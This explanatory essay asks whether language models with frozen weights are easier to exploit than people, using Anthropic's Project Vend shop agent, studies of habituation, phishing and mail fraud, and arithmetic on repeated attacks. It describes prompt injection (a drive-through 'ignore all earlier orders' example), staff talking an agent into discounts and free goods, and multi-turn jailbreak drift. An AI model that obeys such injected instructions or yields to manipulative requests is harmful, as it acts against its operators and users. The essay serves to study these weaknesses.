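# Whether AI models with frozen weights are easier to exploit than people who learn from experience

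## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Most commercial language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on frozen weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, and they change only when the developer updates the model. A person's brain changes with experience. The claim that models are easier to exploit than people rests on this difference, since a trick that has worked once on a model should keep working. An exploit here is an input or situation that reliably gets a person or an AI system to act against its own interests or those of the people it serves.

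A shop worker might give too much change to a customer who talks fast while swapping banknotes. When the till comes up short that evening, she works out why, and she watches the next customer who tries it. If the shop uses a language model to take orders by text, a customer might talk it into a discount that does not exist. When he opens a new session the next morning, with the same instructions to the model and no record of the first conversation, the same words are as likely to work as they were the day before.

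Something close to this happened in 2025, when the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month in the San Francisco office of its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts that staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and even free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why there was a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was issuing them again within days. This case is less clear-cut than the imaginary one because the agent had tools for keeping notes and still repeated the mistake.

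### Training, weights and context

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of simple connected units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the network huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output becomes useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for lay readers, equates learning with this adjustment. After further rounds of training to shape the model's behaviour, the developer deploys it by putting the finished weights on servers, which use them to process users' requests. Processing a request doesn't change the weights, even if the user tells the model that a customer has just cheated it.

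A developer with many users runs many instances of a model at once, and a single instance can handle many conversations at the same time. All instances of a version are copies with the same weights.

The context does change during use. It consists of the text and other input the model can see during one session, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages it has opened. A line in the context warning of a false refund story may well lead the model to refuse the next one, an effect researchers call in-context learning. But the warning works only while it remains in the context. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that nothing carries over once a session ends, unless the product has a memory feature that saves notes outside the weights and puts them back into the context later. By contrast,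 an update to the weights is the developer's decision, usually takes a training run, and then applies in every session of every copy.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues formalize this in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. A system draws its output for an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, which can include weights, stored notes and earlier turns of the conversation. In a fully frozen system, z never changes, so the same input always gives the same distribution, whoever the user is. A system can adapt through its context, through an external store that outlasts the session, or through its weights. A chatbot with frozen weights and a memory feature is therefore not a fully frozen system, because it can retain information without changing its weights.

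Developers have a reason to keep weights frozen. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that static weights build trust because what worked yesterday should work today. That consistency also helps attackers, since an exploit they found yesterday should still work today. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend knew of no lab that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) still described a language model in November 2026 as "trained once, frozen and deployed".

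### Genome and brain, weights and context

A comparison with biology makes the claim look natural. People have a slow layer, the genome, which natural selection changes over generations and which stays fixed during one person's life, and a fast layer, the brain, which learns. A deployed model has weights that change at each update and a context that changes with every line of a session.

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares models with fixed weights to the water flea *Daphnia*. A flea that detects chemicals from predators grows a protective helmet and a tail spine, while a genetically identical flea in safe water grows neither. Similarly, a model with fixed weights gives different outputs as the prompt varies. Ku, Griffiths and Chan also trained small networks to label handwritten characters, which the networks could do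 by copying the label from a matching example in the prompt or by using a mapping stored in their weights. The networks learned to copy when the correct labels kept changing during training and the prompt's labels were accurate. They relied less on copying when the prompt's labels were often wrong.

These were four-layer toy networks, so the result does not transfer directly to commercial models. It does suggest that a fast layer's flexibility helps when the cues are reliable but is a weakness in a fraud, where the fraudster supplies the cues.

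The slow layer in this comparison is the genome for people and the weights for a model, and the two hold different things. Evolution acts on heritable information that builds a brain, which then does its own learning, as *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes. A model's weights hold what the model has already learned, including languages, facts and, very probably, many written accounts of past frauds. As a rough indication of the difference, *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) puts the human genome at around 3 billion base pairs, while the largest model that Fan and colleagues studied, which is far from the frontier, has 27 billion weights.

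In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) compare a model's training to an individual's development, and the research community, with its teams and publications, to evolution. On this view, a deployed model is closer to an adult whose education has stopped than to a genome. They write that deployed models "learn essentially nothing" and that the learning is left to the human experts who build the next model.

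Developers can also edit weights deliberately to fix a particular failure, whereas nobody can edit an adult's genome to make them less gullible. Developers usually do this through further training, but Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights without any training. They gave it access to the weights, its graded answers and a way to test changes. One of the model's edits raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The edits targeted answers that ran out of space, often because of endless repetition, so the experiment supports the idea that deliberate edits can work but doesn't test whether they would stop a con.

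The fast layers don't match well either, because a person still remembers some of an afternoon's learning a month later. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a rival comparison that fits better. In it, the context resembles the brain's quick memory for episodes, the weights resemble long-term memory, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) resembles the consolidation that happens in sleep. *Nested Learning* (2025) identifies the same gap, since a model learns something within its context but no process transfers that knowledge to the more persistent levels. In a deployed model, consolidation happens only when the developer trains the model further.

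### The case that models are worse off

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make the case in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which IEEE Spectrum published before Schneier reposted it on his blog in January 2026. Prompt injection means wording an input so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. In their example, a drive-through customer orders a burger and adds an instruction to ignore all earlier orders and hand over the cash. They write that language models comply with such instructions, though no worker would.

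According to the essay, people have layered defences. Instincts and cultural habits give them a sense of what is normal and what is risky. Through social learning, they remember who has helped and who has cheated. Training for the situation gives them procedures, approvals and a manager to ask. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off. Language models, by contrast, "do not learn human defenses from repeated interactions".

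That last point is the only part of the argument that depends on frozen weights. The other faults on Schneier and Raghavan's list are that models take in trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel, that they answer when they should admit doubt, that they aim to please, and that developers train them for the average case when security depends on the extreme one. A model could have all of these faults even if it updated its weights every night, and could in principle avoid most of them with frozen weights. Schneier and Raghavan describe the overconfidence and the eagerness to please as training choices.

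The essay also argues from examples and offers no measured comparison of people and models on the same trick. Its human examples make people look easier to exploit than its thesis suggests. In the 1990s and 2000s, one fraudster telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers presumably had all the human defences, yet the trick kept working on new victims for years.

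### The reply

That case illustrates a limit of individual learning. A manager who has been through such a call will hang up on the next one, but managers at other restaurants won't learn from her experience unless someone tells them. A developer that sees one copy of a model fail can change the model, or the safeguards around it, and deliver the change to every copy it controls. Schneier and Raghavan concede that vendors can block specific techniques once someone discovers them, but they deny that any general safeguard exists for today's models and expect an endless supply of new attacks.

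Anthropic's shop is a small example of both halves. After the first failures, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), the operators moved the agent to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5), rewrote its instructions, made it check prices before quoting them, and added a second agent as its "CEO". After the CEO agent was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO agent approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

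Anthropic adds that staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One trick got the agent to announce that an employee was the elected head of the business. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say which change reduced the discounts. The operators also had not trained a model to resist these tricks or added new defences against them, so the episode is a weak test of how much a determined repair could achieve. Still, people learned from the agent's failures, and its behaviour improved without the agent itself learning. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, which is close to the workplace training that Schneier and Raghavan count among the human defences.

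Forgetting can also protect a model. The most damaging frauds on people tend to be slow. In "pig-butchering" schemes, for instance, online fraudsters build trust over many exchanges before they take the money. A model that starts each session afresh has no accumulated trust for them to exploit. If a session does go wrong, the operator can wipe it, which nobody can do for a person who has spent months in a false friendship. The AI expert Simon Willison wipes sessions this way when a model is on the wrong track.

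### Four questions inside "more exploitable"

The dispute is hard to settle as stated because "more exploitable" runs together four questions:

- How often does the first attempt work?
- How often does the same trick work again on the same target?
- How many others does it work on?
- How long does it stay open?

Frozen weights make little difference on a first attempt, when neither the worker nor the model has any experience of the trick. Whether it succeeds depends on the worker's upbringing and job training, or on the model's training data and safeguards. The faults that Schneier and Raghavan describe mostly concern first attempts.

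Frozen weights make a model more vulnerable to repeated attempts. Suppose a trick works in 5% of new sessions. If nothing carries over between sessions and nobody intervenes, each session is an independent draw, and the chance of at least one success in n sessions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% after 20 attempts and more than 99% after 100. A worker who is equally easy to fool at the start recognises a returning customer, and a failed attempt puts her on guard as much as a successful one. But her advantage depends on her noticing, and repetition can also dull her attention through habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus.

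Because copies of a model share the same weights, a trick that works on one will probably work on the others, at least where their instructions and safeguards are similar. The CEO agent in Anthropic's shop was meant to restrain the shopkeeper, but it ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. People vary more, so a con that works on one manager may fail on the next, though the telephone fraudster needed only a few who would listen.

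How long an exploit works on a model depends on how soon someone detects it and how soon a working fix reaches the copies. Some models get new weights far more often than others. The coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, and that Anthropic will not retire it before November 2027. A developer can change the safeguards around a model without waiting for new weights, and new weights do not guarantee that the weakness has gone. Anthropic says the eagerness to please that cost the shop money under Claude Sonnet 3.7 was still there after the move to newer models.

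## How people adapt within a lifetime, and how well it protects them

The shop worker who gave too much change can become harder to fool in three ways. If customers swap banknotes in front of her all day, she may habituate to the patter and stop being distracted by it. If the till comes up short, she may learn from the loss by tracing it to the customer who caused it. Or a colleague may describe the trick to her before anyone tries it on her.

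Only the colleague's warning can protect her the first time she encounters the trick. To learn from an outcome, she has to lose something, notice the loss and work out its cause. Habituation requires only repetition, without any loss or understanding, so it can weaken her response to a manager's warnings as easily as her response to a swindler's pitch.

### The habituation curve

Habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning, is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. Rankin and colleagues set out the usual definition in 2009, and the review *Habituation to pain* quotes it. It excludes declines caused by tired muscles or by senses that have adapted or tired. Someone who no longer jumps when a door slams every few minutes has habituated, as long as she still hears the door and could still jump.

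Researchers agree on about ten regularities of habituation, and Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, tested a mathematical model against them. The most basic regularity is that the response falls towards a stable level, which may or may not be zero. The fall is often exponential, though it can also be linear, and the response sometimes rises briefly before it falls. The exponential case follows this curve:

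R(n) = R∞ + (R0 − R∞)e^(−kn)

R0 is the strength of the response to the first presentation, R(n) its strength after n earlier presentations, R∞ the level at which it settles, and k the speed of the decline. Suppose someone looks at a new pop-up message for 10 seconds, her viewing time will eventually settle at 2 seconds, and k is 0.5. She looks at the second pop-up for 6.9 seconds, the third for 4.9, the sixth for 2.7 and the eleventh for 2.1. Each exposure removes about 39% of the remaining gap between her viewing time and 2 seconds. For a model that keeps nothing between sessions, k is zero from one session to the next.

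The curve describes one unbroken run of repetitions. If the pop-ups stop for a day, her attention will recover at least partly, an effect psychologists call spontaneous recovery. But after several rounds of repetition and rest, her attention declines faster or further. People also habituate faster to frequent or weak stimuli, and may show no observable habituation to very intense ones.

*Learning in Plants*, a review of research on the touch-sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists generalization among the regularities of habituation. Habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar ones, though a sufficiently different stimulus still gets a response. A strong, novel stimulus can also restore the response to the old one, which is called dishabituation. A loud alarm might make someone who ignores pop-ups read the next few properly, but this effect fades if the alarm goes off every day.

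The psychologist Allan Wagner's model, which Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues tested, offers a mechanism for why responses weaken with repetition and later recover. It treats the mind's representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, active or refractory (temporarily unable to respond). In the simulations, a strong stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each time step, 10% of the active elements become refractory, and only 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. A second presentation soon after the first finds few inactive elements to activate, so the response is weaker. After a long enough pause, the elements can be activated again, which produces spontaneous recovery.

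In the model, habituation can last for days because the surroundings come to predict the stimulus and push its elements straight into the refractory state. Habituation would then be specific to the surroundings in which it developed, and *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it can be. An office worker who has stopped reacting to a type of message at her desk might therefore react to it again at home.

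Habituation makes a stimulus stop seeming unusual without any judgement about whether it is safe. The interruption reflex that Schneier and Raghavan say people have depends on something seeming unusual, so habituation can weaken it.

### Rewards that wear off

Many exploits work through a reward, such as a prize, a compliment or the small pleasures built into an app. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that rewards are also subject to habituation. This implies that a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely, weakens with repetition, whereas theories of reinforcement usually assume that it keeps its strength.

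Lloyd and colleagues' main evidence comes from animals that worked to switch on a light. The animals responded less and less within a session, and their response rate was lower when rewards were more frequent. A full stomach can't explain this, as it might with food, because the animals didn't consume the light. Lloyd and colleagues propose a continuum of how quickly rewards and other events habituate, with food, water and pain at the slow end and weak sensory events at the fast end. They believe most of the rewards that govern daily life, including smiles and praise, are closer to the sensory end.

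If they are right, people have some natural protection against crude engineered rewards. The same chime or badge should lose its appeal within days, whether or not the user understands what it is for. But a designer can get around this by changing the reward. Clinicians who use rewards in treatment offer several kinds because they have found that variety keeps patients responding. In studies of eating, people who had slowed down on one food started again when researchers offered them another, and watching television during a meal made people eat more. An app that rotates its rewards could exploit the same effects, though this is an inference from animal and clinical work.

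People also habituate at different rates. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which people who habituated slowly to food rewards were more likely to become obese. A reward that bores most users within a week may keep motivating a minority, and that may be enough for an exploiter.

### How people stop noticing warnings

People also habituate to messages meant to protect them. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people over days and weeks, because earlier studies had mostly packed many warnings into one short laboratory session.

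In their first experiment, 15 people viewed computer screens in a brain scanner once a day for five days. The screens included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. An eye tracker counted how many points on an image people fixed their gaze on. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and activity in visual areas of the brain also declined with repetition. Attention recovered a little overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. In another scanner study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues saw visual processing drop sharply on only the second exposure to a warning.

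Less attention doesn't always mean worse behaviour, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people had to act on the warnings. The researchers built an Android app store and had 102 students download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on this list before they started.

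At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, while those who saw warnings that changed appearance every time still refused 76%.

In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted, small losses of attention add up. For the unchanging design, each additional warning multiplied the odds of a refusal by e^(−0.027), or about 0.973. An average student saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks, enough to lower the odds from about 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, or the refusal rate from 89% to 54%. Students also did better after a break of a day or more, though the evidence for this was weaker.

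Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Some students may also have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because the researchers had checked that the apps were safe and nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning. But both groups had that experience, so it can't easily account for the 21-point gap between them. In ordinary life, habituation and this kind of learning probably work together, because nothing bad happens after most of the warnings that people click through.

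An attacker can benefit from habituation without causing it. Vance and colleagues cite an average of nearly 26 notifications a day on Android phones, almost all of them harmless. If habituation generalizes, these notifications could weaken people's response to a rare security warning that looks similar. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examine this possibility in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. An attacker could also exploit habituation deliberately. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people clicked through a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, and only 14% noticed immediately when the researchers changed the text.

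### What phishing training changed

Phishing messages imitate legitimate ones to get people to open a harmful link or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The lesson comes right after the mistake, which does no damage. If people learn well from bad outcomes, this training should be close to ideal.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health. The employer randomly divided 19,789 staff into five groups of about 3,950 and, over eight months in 2023, sent each person one fake phishing email a month from a set of ten. In four of the groups, clicking the link opened a training page, which was either static or interactive and either gave general advice or discussed the email the person had just fallen for. In the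 control group, clicking opened an error page that did not mention phishing.

Averaged over the ten emails, staff in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to about 14%). The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. The table gives the click rates for six of them.

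| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reset of a suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training reduced clicks on the login email by about two thirds, but it made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email, the most effective of the ten. An attacker who switched from the login story to the vacation story would gain far more clicks than the training had prevented.

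The 1.7-point difference understates a lesson's effect on someone who receives it. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, and about 90% of staff didn't click in a typical month. Most who did click paid it little attention. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. The error page may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would shrink the difference further.

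Completed interactive training looked more promising. Staff in the interactive groups who finished at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw the training without finishing it. But finishing was not randomly assigned, and the people who worked through every question may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues argue that if careful people simply finish more training, those who finished the static lessons should also have done better, and they did not. This is some evidence that the training itself helped. But finishing an interactive lesson takes more effort, because the button that marks it as complete appears only after the last question, so the people who finish one may be more diligent than those who finish a static page. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the 19% would hold for everyone else.

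Among staff given static lessons, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later email. Selection may explain this too, because only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions.

The employer also required all staff to take a general security course once a year. This is closer to a warning, since staff take the course whether or not anyone has ever tricked them. Ho and colleagues found no significant relation between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. People who had finished it in the past month did about as well as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier. The study had no group that hadn't taken the course, so it can't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone shared.

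By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. Learning from experience did not stop most staff from eventually clicking, but the attacker kept changing the email. The ten emails used variations on five basic stories, so the trial mainly measured how well people applied a lesson to a new story or a variant of an old one. It provides much weaker evidence on whether the same email would work twice on the same person, which is where people should have their clearest advantage over a model with frozen weights.

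Other field trials also found little benefit from training. Ho and colleagues summarise a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees, in which staff who received training clicked more often than staff who received none. An earlier randomized trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. Laboratory studies have mostly had more favourable results, but their volunteers may spend several minutes on the material, and in one study they spent 15. People seem able to learn these lessons when they take the time to study them, but they rarely do so at work.

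### People who fall for fraud repeatedly

Records from four mail scams seem to suggest that a victim of fraud is a good prospect for the next fraudster, which is not what one might expect if people learn from being cheated. The US Postal Inspection Service seized the databases of two sweepstakes and lottery operations and two that sold fake psychic readings, which together covered about two decades. Researchers linked names across the databases, so they could follow individual victims without relying on the victims' memory or willingness to admit what had happened.

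*Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of the victims paid more than once. The 8.8% of victims who paid more than 20 times lost an average of $1,771 each. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025), this group supplied 62% of the scammers' revenue. The average victim paid about nine times.

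The payments also became more frequent. On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first payment and the second, but among people who had paid more than 20 times, the gap between later payments shrank to 20 days. The amounts stayed small, so many people may never have noticed a loss large enough to learn from. Customers of the psychic scams sent about $20 the first time, $32 the second, and roughly the same amount each time after that. Sweepstakes victims sent around $23 throughout.

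Age made a moderate difference. Among the 1.33 million victims in *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), people in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than people in their 50s, while those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. The databases don't record unanswered letters, so older people may have paid again more often only because they received more letters.

That gap in the records makes it hard to tell whether victims learned. The scammers kept lists of people who had paid, and anyone on such a list could expect more letters. A victim who answered two letters out of a hundred might have learned a great deal and would still count as a repeat victim. The shrinking intervals between payments have a similar weakness. Only people who pay often reach a twentieth payment, so the short intervals late in the series come from a different mix of people than the long ones at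 the start.

Susceptible people are also more common among victims than in the general population. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a fraudulent letter. Of these, 100 are trusting and answer such letters half the time, and the other 900 are wary and answer only 5% of them. About 50 trusting people and 45 wary ones will answer. If nobody learns anything, these 95 victims will answer a second letter of the same kind 28.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the whole population. If each victim instead learns enough to halve their own risk, they will still answer 14.3% of the time, so victims remain easier to cheat than the average person even though all of them have become more careful.

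The phishing trial offers some evidence that people differ in this way. Staff received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on roughly 12.7% of them. If everyone had the same chance of clicking each time, about 1% of staff would have clicked four or more times, but 3.5% did. Part of the excess could come from people who read more of their email. Some people also expose themselves to more attempts at mail and telephone fraud. The announcement *Research highlights the impact of routine activities and social factors* links the number of types of fraud that older people had experienced to habits such as opening junk mail and answering unknown calls, and to loneliness and financial vulnerability.

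The 38% of victims who paid only once don't prove that people learn, either. Some may have recognised the fraud, but others may have run out of money, moved house, died, or paid a different scammer whose records nobody seized. The National Institute of Justice's *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* notes that victims' reasons for stopping or carrying on varied widely. To measure learning, researchers would have to send the same offer to similar people with and without an earlier loss, and the scammers' records don't provide that comparison.

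### Warnings that reduced repeat fraud

An experiment by much of the same research team did measure the effect of telling victims what had happened to them. When US postal inspectors identify an address where fraudsters receive payments, they intercept envelopes sent there and eventually return them to the victims. According to *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025), the returned envelope normally has a yellow return-to-sender sticker and no explanation. A victim could easily assume the address was wrong and mail the payment again.

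In *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the return addresses from such envelopes to groups. The Postal Inspection Service sent one group a letter telling them that they had sent money to a scam, that other scammers might target them, and how to recognise a fraudulent offer. Another group received the same letter and then five "Fraud Fighter" mailings, two weeks apart. The control group received no warning.

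Over the next four months, inspectors checked newly detained mail for the same addresses. The single letter reduced the rate of repeat victimization by 8.6% compared with the control group, and the series of mailings reduced it by 22.4%. This is good evidence that victims can learn, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random and measured real payments rather than quiz answers. It is also evidence against the pessimistic reading of the scammers' records, since people who had already paid changed their behaviour after a few pieces of mail.

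These are relative reductions, so most of the people who would have paid again still did. The inspectors could see only the payments they intercepted, so a victim who fell for a telephone scam instead, or for a mail scam they had not yet found, would have counted as a success.

Even so, the mailings compare well with phishing training, plausibly for several reasons. Everyone who received the letter had recently sent money to a scam, and the letter linked that payment to the fraud, which the yellow sticker had not done. The later mailings repeated the message in varied forms, which is roughly in line with Vance and colleagues' results, although DeLiema and colleagues did not compare varied mailings with identical ones. By contrast, many of the hospital staff closed the training page as soon as it appeared.

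A reminder may help people as much as the content of a lesson. In a second trial by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues also summarise, phishing training produced a small improvement. But trained staff did no better than staff who received only an email about the consequences of failing again.

The mail experiment does not show how well a warning protects someone who has not yet lost anything. Langton and DeLiema say that future research should test their mailings on such people. The existing evidence comes mainly from security training and suggests that the benefit is short-lived. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored higher on security quizzes after a course, but their scores fell back to the starting level within four or five months, and in one case within a month. A colleague's warning may well protect the shop worker from the next customer who swaps banknotes,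 but she is likely to need another warning within a year.

People can also protect each other without teaching each other anything. Lain and colleagues' 15-month study suggests that a minority of staff report malicious emails soon after receiving them. If the employer then deletes the email from every other inbox, one employee's report protects colleagues who would have clicked on it.

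## What a deployed model retains from an encounter

A shop worker who has once heard the patter used in a short-change scam keeps some memory of it, even if she only half noticed what the customer was doing. A model with frozen weights keeps a record of the encounter in its context until the session ends, and afterwards only if the product around it has stored something.

Suppose a customer tells a shop's ordering assistant that the manager has promised him 30% off, and the assistant refuses. The assistant draws each reply y from a probability distribution:

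p(y | x, c; θ)

Here x is the customer's latest message, c is everything else in the context, and θ is the weights. This is the formula from Pacchiardi and colleagues, with the system's state split into c, which changes during use, and θ, which doesn't. Before the customer writes, c contains only the operator's instructions. After the first exchange, it also contains his claim and the refusal, and both can affect every later reply. If he then says that the manager is on the phone and getting angry, the reply can depend on his earlier attempt. When the session ends, c contains only the operator's instructions again, and the next customer with the same story faces the same distribution of replies as the first one did.

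The operator may keep a transcript, but it has no effect on the model until someone puts it in the model's context or trains the model on it. A coding assistant that learns nothing from its users can repeat a mistake even after a hundred corrections, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system as one that updates its state from the input, its own output and feedback from the environment. In a fraud, that feedback often comes after the encounter. A shop worker who finds the till short that evening is still the person who served the customer. But if a manager discovers a false discount a day later, the session in which the model granted it may be over. The discovery then never reaches the model's context, which may end with the customer's thanks.

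### What forgetting is worth to an attacker

After a refusal, the customer can open a new session and try again. If a trick works in 5% of new sessions, the chance of at least one success passes one half by the 14th attempt (using the earlier formula, 1 − 0.95ⁿ). On average, the first success comes on the 20th attempt.

If the target's susceptibility halves after each attempt, the chances of success run 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. The chance of at least one success can't be higher than the sum of these, which never exceeds 10% however many attempts there are. With unlimited attempts, it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …), or about 9.7%. More than half of that risk comes from the first attempt.

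The table adds a slower learner, whose susceptibility falls by a tenth each time.

| Target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps nothing between attempts | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | approaches 100% |
| Susceptibility falls by a tenth after each attempt | 5% | 28.2% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Susceptibility halves after each attempt | 5% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

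These figures are illustrative and rest on strong assumptions. The calculation assumes that attempts on the model are independent and that this particular trick has a 5% chance of working each time. That is possible because models choose their outputs partly at random. But if 5% of tricks always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed one gains the attacker nothing. The calculation also assumes that nobody monitors the attempts, but a provider that does might ban the account long before the hundredth one.

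The calculation for the two learners assumes that the target notices every attempt. If her susceptibility halves only after attempts she notices, and she notices half of them, an attacker who never gives up has about an 18% chance of eventually succeeding. If she notices one in ten, the chance is about 59%. The victims of the mail scams, who lost around $20 at a time, may often have failed to notice. Halving is also a generous estimate of how fast people learn, since the "Fraud Fighter" letter and its five follow-up mailings together reduced repeat victimization by only 22.4%.

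The attacker can learn too, and he retains what he learns even when the model doesn't. If his chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt as he improves his story, he has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 64% if he never improves. He also risks less by failing, since a failed attempt on a person can lose him the target and perhaps bring in the police, while a failed attempt on a fresh session may lose him a few minutes.

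This advantage matters only to an attacker who needs a particular target. A fraudster who approaches a new person each time is also in the situation described in the table's first row, because none of those people has met him before.

### Learning within a session

A frozen model can adapt during a session through in-context learning. The operator might include an example of a customer who invented a promise, along with the right reply. Or the user might point out a mistake, and the model might avoid it for the rest of the conversation.

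*Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) reviews some of the methods researchers have built on this effect. In Reflexion, an agent (a model that can take actions through software tools) writes about why an attempt failed and uses what it wrote to plan the next one. TextGrad produces written criticism of a prompt to guide its revision, much as a gradient guides changes to the weights in training. GEPA improves prompts by a process modelled on evolution, using records of the model's runs. In some settings, it has outperformed reinforcement learning, a form of training that changes the weights in response to rewards. So changing the text a model is given can sometimes improve its performance as much as changing its weights, at least on the tasks researchers have tried.

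These methods depend on feedback on how well an attempt went, such as an error message or a failed check. A successful con may produce no such feedback, so the methods are better suited to fixing a bug in a program than to catching a liar, unless someone tells the model that it has been fooled.

According to the same review, the benefits of these methods are also short-lived, because the methods build a context for a single interaction and knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that even within a session, current language models can lose capability as the context grows, a problem known as context rot. The models' safeguards can also weaken during a conversation, leaving them more open to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. False examples in the context can mislead a model too.

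A long conversation can drift away from its original instructions without an attacker, but an attacker can also steer it. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, someone asks a series of chemistry questions that each seem harmless but gradually shift what the system is willing to answer.

Staying in one session is therefore a different attack from starting a new one each time. A new session returns the chance of success to 5%, because it removes both the evidence of the attacker's lies and the effect of his persistence. In a long session, the chance may fall because the conversation contains evidence that he has already lied, or rise because the pressure accumulates and the original instructions become a smaller part of the context. An attacker can try both approaches and use whichever works better.

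### The shop that went back to discounts

Anthropic's shop shows both kinds of adaptation, within a conversation and through notes, over a longer period than most experiments. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran it with Anthropic. The AI agent running the shop was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Customers wrote to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop's full history would not fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so the agent had tools for keeping notes.

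In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the agent could follow an argument during a conversation, but its plan to stop offering discount codes lasted only days. Anthropic's account does not make clear whether the agent failed to record the plan, failed to look it up, or read it and gave in anyway. Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase, but it also suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Better notes would help with learning and memory but might do little to make the agent less willing to grant requests.

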